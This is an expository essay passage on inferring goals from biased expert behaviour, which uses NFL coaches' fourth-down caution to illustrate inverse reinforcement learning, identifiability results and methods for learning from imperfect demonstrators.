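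The game produced a small imitation gap. The starting catcher had woken up with a headache, which Miles could take into account but the program could not. The program also gave Miles some protection from blame. Before the game, he joked to the Associated Press, in a story carried by Medicine Hat News, that it "won't be my fault" if a good player was left out. His job was at little risk anyway, since the team had already secured the top playoff seed and one of its founders called his job "pretty safe".

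According to *MLB Reportedly Outlaws Use of Dugout iPads to Access AI* (Sam, 2026), as many as a third of Major League Baseball teams had used AI tools on dugout tablets for advice on matters such as substitutions and pitch calls before the league stopped the practice in July 2026. Any of those tools that learned from managers' past choices would also have inherited the managers' shared habits.

### Copying a bias in order to predict it

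Whether an inherited bias is a fault depends on what the policy is for. A policy meant to predict people should copy their biases. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) applies this to goal recognition, which means working out where someone is heading from the first part of their route. In its example, a person can walk to the grocery store by going east and then north, or north and then east. Both routes take the same time, but the person always goes north first to pass through a park. If they set off east, a system that assumes only efficient walking can't tell whether they are going to the store or the office. A system that has learned the habit will correctly favour the office.

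GRAIL trains a separate imitation policy for each possible goal, then picks the goal whose policy best matches the movements so far. Elhadad and colleagues tested it in a small grid world and with a simulated robot arm, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. When the simulated walkers consistently preferred certain routes, GRAIL's scores were nearly perfect, while a system that had learned the best route to each goal scored between 0.3 and 0.5. GRAIL's advantage was smaller, about 0.1 to 0.3, for walkers who wasted moves. When the robot arm moved efficiently and without noise, GRAIL matched the standard approach or did slightly worse.

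Elhadad and colleagues designed the biased routes themselves and gave the system a short list of possible goals, so real people's goals would be harder to infer. But the same reasoning applies to an NFL defence preparing for a fourth down. It needs to predict whether the other team will kick, and the 85% in Brill and colleagues' model is useful for that without correction.

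## Inferring the goal behind biased choices

A defence can predict a coach's kicks without considering his motives, but a learner that has to win games can't ignore them. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the coach's goal from his choices, so that the learner can pursue it without repeating his mistakes. But a coach who fears blame wants both to win and to keep his job. An inverse method that fits his choices well will recover a mixture of these goals, and a policy trained to maximise that mixture will kick as he does, only more consistently. Training a policy to win requires separating the two goals, and choices alone are poor evidence for doing so.

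### What coaches appear to maximise

Sandholtz and colleagues made the fullest attempt to infer NFL coaches' objective from their decisions, using public records of plays from 2014 to 2022. Their method, inverse optimisation, assumes that the coaches' choices were the best ones and looks for an objective that would make them so, whereas an ordinary fourth-down study fixes the objective and looks for the best choice.

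Inferring the goal requires a model of what follows each choice. The researchers describe a situation by which team has the ball, the down, the field position in ten-yard bands and the distance to go. From past plays, they estimate how often each choice leads to each new situation. They value each new situation by the points a team can expect from there if both sides play like the league average. Like Romer, they use third-down plays to make up for the shortage of fourth-down attempts. Each option then has a probability distribution over values.

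Sandholtz and colleagues assume that a coach judges each option by one quantile of its possible results rather than by its mean. The τ (tau) quantile is the value that the result falls at or below with probability τ. At τ = 0.5, the coach compares the options' medians. At 0.2 he compares fairly bad results, and at 0.8 fairly good ones.

In the running example, we measure value in win probability and treat the punt as certain to leave the team at 51%. An attempt leaves the team at 47% if it fails, which happens 36% of the time, and at 57% if it succeeds. For any τ up to 0.36, the attempt's quantile is 47%, so the coach punts. For any higher τ, it is 57%, so he goes for it. When a field goal is also an option, the best choice can change more than once. On fourth and 4 at the 38-yard line, it moves from a punt to a field goal attempt and then to going for it as τ rises.

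To fit τ, the researchers count how often the coaches' choices differ from the best choice at each value, and keep the value with the smallest loss:

loss(τ) = decisions that differ from the best choice at τ / all decisions.

Every disagreement counts equally, whether the choice cost the team a tenth of a point or three points.

They also fitted τ to the recommendations of a public win-probability model, to compare them with the coaches' choices on the same scale. The coaches' choices fitted low quantiles, and in almost every range of win probability they were more cautious than the model recommended. The gap was widest for teams in their own half with a low chance of winning. In the opponent's half, coaches whose chance of winning was below 5% took about as much risk as the model recommended. Coaches' tolerance for risk rose over the nine seasons, and it rose more in the opponent's half.

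Coaches were very similar in their own half, where none had a typical τ above that of a policy that maximises average points. They varied much more in the opponent's half, where about half of them were bolder than that policy when their chance of winning was below 20%. Bolder coaches also did slightly better. After adjustment for team strength and field half, a 0.1 higher τ was associated with about 0.08 more points gained per fourth down, but the regression explains only about 6% of the variation.

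Coaches took more risk in the opponent's half than in their own, though the method may have produced part of that difference. The win-probability model uses the same objective everywhere on the field, but its fitted τ was also higher in the opponent's half. This surprised the researchers, who suspect it is partly a selection effect, because better teams face more of their fourth downs there. A change in τ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the coach's goal changed.

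Many values of τ also fit equally well. Each half of the field contains only about fifty situations, usually with two serious options in each, so a range of τ can imply identical choices. A coach who always punts could have any sufficiently low τ. Sandholtz and colleagues report the middle of the range of tied values and resample the games to show the uncertainty.

The problem becomes severe if attitudes to risk differ across three or more regions of the field, each with its own τ, because the best fit is then no longer unique. Coaches have three possible actions, so an analyst can sort the situations into three groups by the coaches' most common choice and give each group a τ that makes that choice best. Further splits cannot improve the fit, and the data provide no reason to prefer one split to another. The researchers therefore used two regions divided at midfield, although dividing the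 field at the 40-yard line fitted about as well.

They accept that no coach's objective is exactly a quantile, and that the true objective may combine win probability, points, experience and social conformity. A low τ is best read as a measure of caution. Fear of blame would produce a low τ, but so would a mistaken belief about the odds, because the method takes the odds from past plays and assumes coaches know them.

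### Blame or a false belief

In the running example, a coach might punt either because the blame penalty is above about 6.7 points or because the coach believes the attempt succeeds less than 40% of the time.

A mixture of the two explanations can also explain the choice to punt. A coach who believes the chance of success is q expects going for it to add 10q − 4 points of win probability and to fail with probability 1 − q. He punts if avoiding blame for a failure is worth more to him than (10q − 4) / (1 − q) points.

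| What the coach believes the chance of success is | Blame cost above which he punts |
|---|---|
| 64% (the true rate) | 6.7 points |
| 60% | 5.0 points |
| 55% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points |
| 45% | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 0 points |

Observing more situations doesn't help if the coach's beliefs could be wrong in any way at all. Let p be the true chance of success, and let W_s and W_f be the win probabilities after a success and a failure, in percentage points. A coach who knows p and has a blame cost of c values going for it exactly as much as a coach with no fear of blame who believes that the chance of success is

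q = p − (1 − p) × c / (W_s − W_f).

In the running example, c = 6.7 gives q = 0.64 − 0.36 × 0.67, or 0.40. The two coaches see the same advantage in every option, so they make the same choice. If they choose with Boltzmann noise, they even make it equally often, and a million recorded fourth downs would fit both of them equally well. (For a very large c the formula gives a q below zero, which nobody can believe, but a coach who was certain of failure would normally punt there too.)

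The first explanation calls for removing the blame cost, and the second for replacing the coach's estimate of the odds with recorded results. In the running example, either correction leads to going for it, because recorded results give the 64% chance of success. But suppose the coach gives an untried play a 30% chance of success. If he judges odds accurately but fears blame, the team should kick. If he underestimates this play by the same 24 percentage points as the old one, its true chance is 54% and the team should run it.

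The explanations also predict different reactions to change. Suppose an owner gives the coach a long contract, which lowers his penalty for blame from 7 points to 3. If he punts because he fears blame, he will now go for it, since he needs only a 54% chance of success. If he punts because he misjudges the odds, he will keep punting. Showing him reliable success rates in private should change his mind only if he had misjudged the odds, as Romer expected.

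### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The fourth-down case is an instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. A coach's record is therefore compatible with wanting to win, wanting to punt, or wanting nothing at all.

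Armstrong and Mindermann show that the natural preference for the simplest explanation favours some absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In one absurd explanation, the coach wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, he is rewarded for doing exactly what he did. Both need little more than a description of his behaviour. The two researchers also show that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and the program about as long. For example, a timid coach who wants to win would make the same choices as a coach who wants to lose but pursues that goal very badly.

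A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally and call it a conjecture. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on data being scarce, since they assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these, but they see "no reason for despair". People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share such assumptions. The assumption that a football coach wants to win is unusually strong, because nobody seriously thinks otherwise. It rules out absurd explanations of a coach's choices, but the coach could still be afraid of blame or misjudging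 the odds.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to people who learn from experience. They consider someone who repeatedly chooses among options and updates his beliefs from the results as he perceives them, while an observer sees only his choices. If he misperceives results at a constant rate, he behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a world with different odds, so no method based on choices alone can tell the two apart better than guessing would. For example, a coach who recognizes every failure but mistakes three of every eight successes for failures would see a true 64% success rate as 40%.

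The football record includes results as well as choices, so an analyst can use it to check that the true rate is 64% rather than 40%, but not to tell whether the coach believes the rate is 64%.

Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer who can intervene sometimes does better. For example, if the observer makes a person's favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person will give up on it, while someone with strong confirmation bias will explain the failures away and persist. But this test wouldn't reveal the bias of the coach who overlooks successes, because he registers failures as accurately as anyone else.

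### Learning the bias from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, tests whether a learner can use data to infer how a demonstrator plans, without being told the bias in advance. The learner assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so the researchers tried two further ones. In one version, they gave the learner the demonstrator's rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but the learner assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

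The demonstrators were programs that moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One program planned perfectly and five had built-in biases. Of those five, two discounted future rewards inconsistently, which drew them toward nearby rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and one underestimated it. Each program also had a noisy version, for a total of 12.

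The learner received 8,000 demonstrations and represented the planner with a neural network designed for approximate planning. In the version with some known rewards, it trained the network on the 7,000 demonstrations that had them, then searched for the rewards that would explain the other 1,000. In the version with no known rewards, it first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the biased demonstrations.

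To score each method, the researchers planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

| Demonstrator | Learner assumes an optimal demonstrator | Learner assumes Boltzmann noise | Learns the bias, some rewards known | Learns the bias, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 88% | 75% | 87% | 89% |
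| Underconfident, noisy | 87% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Tempted without foreseeing it, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |

On average, learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than either fixed assumption. But for the underconfident demonstrator, who most resembles a coach who overestimates his chance of failing, the better fixed assumption did about as well as learning the bias. This is likely because a cautious walker takes a detour but still ends up on the best square, which reveals his goal, while a coach who punts never shows what outcome he would have preferred.

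When demonstrations had no noise, the learned neural planners also did worse than an exact planning calculation that assumed a rational demonstrator. The exact calculation earned 98% of the maximum reward for the optimal demonstrator, compared with about 87% for the learned planners, and it did better on all five biased demonstrators. On two of the noisy demonstrators, however, it earned only 9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need an approach between learning biases from scratch and building in known ones.

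Leaving out the initial step, which trained the network to plan optimally, cut the average score to about 3%. Yet this version predicted what the optimal demonstrator would do on new grids more accurately than any other version, with 72% accuracy against 64% for the one that included the step. Its learned planner and reward together fitted the behaviour very well, but the reward was useless.

Neither version would transfer easily to coaches. The first needs decisions where we know what the coach himself wanted, not just that the team wanted to win. The second starts by assuming that the demonstrator is good at getting what he wants. A coach who skilfully protects his job fits that description, so the method would probably treat his fear of blame as part of the goal.

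### How badly a wrong model misleads

Most applications skip this problem and assume the expert is noisily rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the error this assumption causes by simulating people with various biases and known true rewards. When a learner treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its estimate of the reward could be worse than its initial guess.

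In the same experiments, a learner with the right model of the bias often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In the driving example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not he likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals his preference. A learner that knew only the type of bias, not its exact strength, could still outperform one that treated the bias as noise.

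A coach's known fear of blame could be informative in the same way. If we knew that he considered blame as bad as losing 6.7 points, we could infer from his decision to go for it in the running example that he put the chance of success above 64%. If he cared only about winning, the same decision would imply only that he put it above 40%. However, a distorted view of gains and losses, which resembles the weight on losses that Romer considered, was the only bias that never made behaviour more informative in Chan and colleagues' first set of simulations.

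No model of an expert is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. For any dataset from a task with continuous actions, such as steering, they can construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The construction is contrived, because it changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset.

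They then rule out such cases with a condition on how behaviour responds to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes him switch to vanilla. Under the formal version of this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / k) × average divergence between the model and the person,

where k measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In tests with simulated biases and with people playing a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did lead to small errors in the reward.

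For coaches, this limit on the error is loosest where their shared bias is strongest, because a noisily rational model is furthest from their choices there. If coaches go for it 50% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is 0.02. If they go for it 1% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.64, so the limit is about 30 times looser. Hong and colleagues also assume that there is no unlimited ambiguity of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and that the data would identify a single true reward if the learner had the right model.

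Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from the standard models a learner can tolerate. A wrong noise level is harmless under the Boltzmann model because it rescales the inferred reward without changing how policies rank. Skalse and Abate (2024) reached much more pessimistic results in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If a learner is wrong by any amount about the odds the demonstrator had in mind, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a fuller analysis and suggests that most models of behaviour have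 the same weakness.

In the running example, the weakness arises because a coach's choices show how much he values going for it on average, but not how he values success and failure separately. A reward of 57 for success and 47 for failure averages 53.4 at a 64% success rate. So does a reward of 37 for success and about 83 for failure. Confusing the two does no harm while the odds stay at 64%, but at 50% the first averages 52 and the second about 60. With more lopsided rewards, even a tiny error about the odds becomes serious.

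The second reward makes failure better than success, so nobody would propose it for football. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their result, as long as the true reward is still allowed. A career incentive makes that restriction hard to choose. If the learner allows only win probability as a reward, it excludes the absurd cases but also the blame cost. If it allows a separate penalty for failed attempts, it can represent a coach who fears blame, but it can also mistake a coach's false belief for fear of blame.

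*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does, provided the demonstrator's choices fit a reward close to the true one. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about the objective. The guarantee limits the damage from the demonstrator's mistakes, but it is modest for a learner that is supposed to avoid them. If coaches' choices lose 2.3 points of win probability in some situation, the learner could lose about as much and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also excludes experts who never vary their choices, and Romer found situations where coaches almost never do.

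### Assumptions that make some inference possible

Economists have faced the same problem for decades when estimating people's preferences from their decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare dynamic discrete choice with inverse reinforcement learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and explain why choices alone don't determine both rewards and beliefs. If a coach has three options, his choice frequencies provide only two independent numbers, because the three frequencies add up to one. The rewards alone are three unknowns, and his beliefs about what follows each option add many more.

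One way to reduce the unknowns is to assume that people's beliefs match the real odds, which economists call rational expectations. The analyst can then use the recorded odds and concentrate on inferring the goal. Another way is to fix the reward of one action in every situation and measure the other rewards against it. Observing the same person in settings where actions have sufficiently different consequences can also determine that person's rewards up to a constant.

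Sometimes the analyst can assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assume that a server wants only to win the current game, valuing a win at 1 and a loss at 0. With some restrictions on the form of his beliefs, the server's choices of direction then reveal how he thinks each serve affects his chance of winning.

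Sandholtz and colleagues assume that coaches know the odds on fourth down, so they attribute kicking to caution. Applying the tennis method to the same decisions would mean assuming that coaches want only to win, and therefore attributing the kicks to pessimism about going for it. Both explanations could fit the data. The assumption about goals is probably safer in tennis, where choosing which side to serve to is unlikely to get anyone fired.

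A weaker assumption might be enough to distinguish fear of blame from false belief in football. It is that neither a coach's estimate of his chance of gaining one yard nor his blame cost depends on how much the game hinges on the play. If the stakes in the running example double, so that success and failure are 20 points of win probability apart, and the break-even rate stays at 40%, a blame cost of 7 points distorts the choice half as much. A coach who fears blame then goes for it, but a coach who puts his chance of success at 39% still punts because that is below the break-even rate. If coaches grew bolder as the stakes rose, that would therefore suggest they fear blame.

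The assumption that blame carries a constant penalty is weak, since a failure at a critical moment probably attracts more criticism. Sandholtz and colleagues found that coaches are bolder when nearly beaten, but this doesn't show whether pessimism or fear of blame makes them cautious at other times. A kick is almost worthless to a team that is about to lose, so even a coach who is pessimistic about the attempt should go for it, and few people will blame him if it fails.

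Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions remain reliable even when several combinations of rewards and beliefs fit the data. In the running example, suppose a rule change lowers the value of a punt from 51% to 50% and affects nothing else. A coach with accurate beliefs and a blame cost of 8 points would switch from punting to going for it. So would a coach with no fear of blame who believes that the attempt succeeds 35% of the time. An analyst could predict the switch without knowing which description fits the coach, but could not predict from the same record what the coach would do if his job were safer.

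## Using differences in job security to separate blame from the goal

Comparing coaches with different job security might separate their goals from their fear of blame, which one coach's record can't do. In *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, Owens and Roach found that college coaches at risk of losing their jobs go for it less often. If a safer job makes coaches worry less about blame and changes nothing else, the difference between what secure and insecure coaches choose in the same situation shows how much blame distorts their choices. An engineer could estimate that distortion and remove it before training a policy. Nobody appears to have trained a policy this way. The method is derived from the blame model, and Owens and Roach's finding supports only its first step.

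### Comparing two groups of coaches

With Boltzmann noise, the blame model's rule that a coach goes for it if Δ > (1 − p) × c becomes a probability:

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − (1 − p) × c_g)))

Here g is the coach's group, secure or insecure, and c_g is that group's blame cost. The log-odds of going for it, ln(P / (1 − P)), are then simply β(Δ − (1 − p) × c_g). Subtracting one group's log-odds from the other's in the same situation eliminates Δ, the gain in win probability:

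secure log-odds − insecure log-odds = β × (1 − p) × (c_insecure − c_secure)

The estimation takes four steps:

1. Predict each coach's chance of being fired from information available before the season, and divide the coaches into two groups.
2. Count how often each group goes for it in each type of situation, and convert the rates to log-odds.
3. Estimate β from two situations with the same chance of failure, where the gain from going for it differs by a known amount.
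4. Divide the difference in log-odds by β × (1 − p).

Two invented groups of coaches face the running example, where an attempt fails 36% of the time. The secure coaches go for it 79% of the time and the insecure coaches 30%, so their log-odds are 1.32 and −0.85, a difference of 2.17. In a second situation, with the same chance of failure but one more point of win probability to gain, the secure coaches go for it 91% of the time. Their log-odds are about 1 higher than before, so β is about 1. Dividing 2.17 by β and by the 0.36 chance of failure gives about 6. The insecure coaches treat a failed attempt as about 6 points of win probability worse than the secure coaches do.

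With 100 independent decisions from each group, and β already known, the 95% interval would run from about 4 to 8 points. The interval would be wider for real decisions, because each coach has his own habits, so his choices aren't independent of each other.

The subtraction also removes any error that affects both groups' log-odds equally. If all the coaches undervalue going for it by two points, the estimate is still 6. An estimate from a single group would count those two points as fear of blame.

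### Why the comparison needs an anchor

Unfortunately, the same subtraction removes whatever fear of blame the groups have in common. Each row of this table reproduces the 79% and 30% equally well:

| Secure coaches' blame cost | Insecure coaches' blame cost | Implied gain from going for it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 1 point | −0.5 points | Kick |
| 0 points | 6 points | 1.3 points | Go for it |
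| 3 points | 9 points | 2.4 points | Go for it |
| 6 points | 12 points | 3.5 points | Go for it |

A negative blame cost would describe coaches whose reputations benefit from boldness even when it fails. The choices determine the 6-point difference but not the level, so they don't show how much the attempt is worth.

Treating the secure coaches as fearless and copying them works in this example, but it can fail if they also fear blame. Suppose the true blame costs were 8 points for secure coaches and 14 for insecure ones. The secure coaches would then go for it 38% of the time and the insecure coaches 7%. The difference in blame costs would still be 6 points, but an engineer who set the secure coaches' cost to zero would conclude that going for it loses half a point, when it actually gains 2.4.

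The engineer therefore needs a fact from outside these choices to fix the level of blame cost. A group with no blame cost would provide one, if such a group existed. Otherwise, the engineer could extrapolate by assuming that blame cost is proportional to the chance of being fired. If that chance is 40% for the insecure coaches and 10% for the secure coaches, each percentage point adds 0.2 points of blame cost, and the secure coaches' blame cost is 2 points. But proportionality is a strong assumption. If Michael Lewis is right that coaches mainly fear the opinion of other coaches, even a coach nobody could fire would have some blame cost.

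The engineer could also estimate the blame cost from situations where the right answer is known. Suppose that kicking and going for it are known to be equally good in some situation, and that going for it fails half the time. Coaches with no fear of blame would choose each option equally often. If the secure coaches go for it only 18% of the time, their log-odds are −1.5. Dividing 1.5 by the 0.5 chance of failure gives a blame cost of 3 points. The engineer can then use that figure in situations where the answer is unknown, provided the blame cost is the same there. It may not be, since no single blame cost explained all of Romer's goal-line cases.

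Outcome data can also determine the level, and football has plenty of it. Win-probability models already estimate Δ from past results, so comparing coaches with different job security adds little to a football learner's estimate for the average fourth down. The comparison would be more useful for details the record leaves out, such as the exact distance, because correcting a coach's log-odds for blame preserves the information behind his choice. It would also be more useful in fields where results take years to appear.

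### When job security changes more than blame

The central assumption is that job security affects coaches' fourth-down choices only through their concern about blame. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, and choice data can't prove that it holds. Similarly, an economist might use storms at sea to learn how price affects demand for fish, assuming that storms affect sales only through the price. Storms change the supply of fish but presumably not people's appetite for it.

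The most obvious threat to this comparison is team quality. Suppose the blame cost is 3 points for every coach, but secure coaches' teams succeed on 70% of attempts and insecure coaches' teams on 58%. With the other values from the running example, secure coaches go for it 89% of the time and insecure coaches 63%. An engineer who assumed the league's 64% success rate for both groups would wrongly report a 4.3-point difference in blame cost. Using each team's own success rate would help, but each team makes too few attempts in a season for a good estimate.

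Comparing the gap between the groups across situations partly checks whether it comes from blame or talent. With β at 1, a 6-point difference in blame cost shifts the log-odds by 1.2 where attempts fail 20% of the time and by 3.0 where they fail 50% of the time. The hypothetical gap in team quality shifts them by about 1.6 in both situations if the stakes are equal. A gap that grows with the chance of failure therefore looks more like blame than talent. It could also come from mistaken beliefs, which can have exactly the same effect as a blame cost. If secure coaches are secure partly because they judge odds better, anyone using this comparison will mistake their better judgement for less fear of blame.

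Ambition can bias coaches in the opposite direction from fear of blame. Coaches in line for promotion are bolder, which may partly reflect better play, but they may also gamble to attract attention and go for it when they should kick. As the first row of the table shows, if the "secure" group consists of coaches seeking better jobs, their choices may overstate the value of going for it. An engineer who copied them would then replace one career incentive with another. It would be safer to compare insecure coaches with settled ones who are unlikely to move up or down.

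An even better approach would be to follow the same coach as his job security changes for reasons unrelated to his team. A contract extension is a poor example because it usually follows a good season. A change of owner might be a better one, although a new owner may also have views about fourth downs.

### Inferring one reward from several experts

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied a related problem, in which several experts share a goal but face different circumstances. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each expert is noisily optimal. One expert's choices then don't determine the reward, because the analyst can assign any long-run value to each situation and still find a reward that explains the choices. A second expert with the same reward adds a second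 set of equations that the reward must satisfy, which may leave only one solution.

Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be tables of the probabilities that action a leads from each situation to each other one, for the first and second expert. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be their discount factors, which measure how much they care about the future, and let n be the number of situations. The analyst places the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stacks the results for all actions. The choices determine the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when

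rank of the stacked matrix = 2n − 1.

Roughly, the two experts' circumstances have to differ enough that no other reward could explain both.

Adding "fired" to the list of situations makes the theorem fit secure and insecure coaches. Without that change, they seem to be the reverse of the case it covers, because they play the same game with different personal rewards. With it, both coaches place the same value on winning and the same value on staying employed, but a failed gamble is more likely to get the insecure coach fired. If the rank condition held, an engineer could recover the value the coaches place on each aim and train a policy on winning alone.

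To use these differences, the engineer would need to know how much a failed fourth down adds to each coach's chance of being fired, and nobody has measured that. The coaches would also have to know it. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the full reward if some feature of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what anyone does. A coach's love of playing in the rain never affects his choices, because no choice brings rain. That ambiguity is harmless on fourth down, and limiting the reward to a few features, such as winning and keeping the job, makes it easier to identify.

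Imperfect experts can also narrow the range of possible rewards without revealing the exact one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the learner observes one optimal expert and knows the maximum that each of the others could be losing. If the optimal coach goes for it, and another coach kicks and loses at most 3 points by doing so, then going for it must be worth between 0 and 3 points more than kicking. An expert who always acts like the optimal one adds no information about the reward.

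Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal expert but keep the limits on each expert's losses. They accept only rewards that satisfy every limit at once. In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, each knowing only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

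The method did well because the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, so at least one of them knew each shortcut. A shared bias is more like a shortcut that nobody knows. If every coach kicks and each loses at most 3 points by doing so, the gain from going for it could be any number up to 3 points, including a negative one. The limits on these losses are also a kind of anchor, because somebody has to supply them.

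### Weighting experts by skill

Most methods for learning from mixed-quality demonstrations instead estimate which demonstrators are good and learn more from them. The results then depend on how well the signal used for that estimate separates good demonstrators from bad ones.

ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, needs only a record of who did what. It models demonstrator i as a mixture of a common policy π* and random choice:

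πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions)

The expertise ρᵢ(s) is 1 for a demonstrator who follows the common policy and 0 for one who chooses actions at random. ILEED estimates the common policy and each demonstrator's expertise together. In a simulated obstacle course with one competent demonstrator and nine who acted almost randomly, it earned an average reward of 0.91, against 0.18 for behaviour cloning. The competent demonstrator supplied the only consistent pattern in the data.

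Coaches who share a bias are consistent too. In the invented example, secure coaches have a blame cost of 8 points and go for it 38% of the time, while insecure coaches have a blame cost of 14 points and go for it 7% of the time. Suppose the only actions are going for it and kicking. A common policy of always kicking then fits both groups perfectly, with an expertise of 0.24 for the secure coaches and 0.86 for the insecure ones. A common policy of always going for it can't fit either group, because under this model even a coach with no expertise would go for it half the time. ILEED would therefore rate the insecure coaches as the better experts. Beliaev and colleagues leave forms of suboptimality other than noisy actions to future work.

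*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) introduces a successor, IRLEED, that does part of that work. IRLEED gives each demonstrator a personal noise level and a personal reward r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward and εᵢ is that person's bias. It is the closest existing method to the job-security comparison, since a blame cost is one such bias. In simulated grid worlds, it improved on standard inverse reinforcement learning by an average of 30.3%.

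However, the simulated biases in those grid worlds averaged zero. Adding the same amount to r and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves all the choices unchanged, so the true reward isn't the only solution, as Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge. Their practical version penalises large personal biases, which pushes anything the demonstrators share into r. With equal numbers of coaches at 8 and 14 points and a light penalty, the fit would assign the average of 11 points to the goal and the remaining 3 points either way to personal bias. The inferred gain from going for it would be 2.4 − 0.36 × 11, or about −1.6 points, so a policy trained on r would kick.

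*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEOS-IL, which is better suited to a shared bias because it assumes that each demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour in different proportions. A classifier is trained to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and the method uses the differences between demonstrators to separate the two behaviours. If coaches with secure jobs go for it on fourth down more often, attempts and kicks would end up in different groups.

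The differences don't show which group of actions is good, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five examples, though checking one worked about as well. For fourth downs, the choice of expert would decide the result, because a coach who believes in kicking would label the kicks good and the method would learn the bias more cleanly than before. The method also assumes that some examples certainly belong to each group, and it works less well when demonstrators are alike. In tests where 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, 21% to 57% of the actions it first labelled good were bad. Practice in a simulator later corrected most of these errors, but a system learning from coaches would need a realistic simulated league for that.

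### Ranking and scoring demonstrations

An engineer can supply a ranking of the demonstrations instead of inferring who is good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, which starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward that gives better-ranked demonstrations higher totals, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. The policy can extend the improvement seen across the ranking beyond the best demonstration, and it often scored more than twice as high as that demonstration.

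In their simulated robot tests, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. T-REX tolerates a good deal of random error in its rankings, but if a panel of coaches ranked fourth-down decisions and agreed that kicking is sound, the ranking would wrongly favor kicking, and the policy would become more cautious than the most cautious coach in the data. Ranking coaches by job security would reverse that preference, but the ranking alone wouldn't set a limit, so the policy could end up going for it on fourth and 20.

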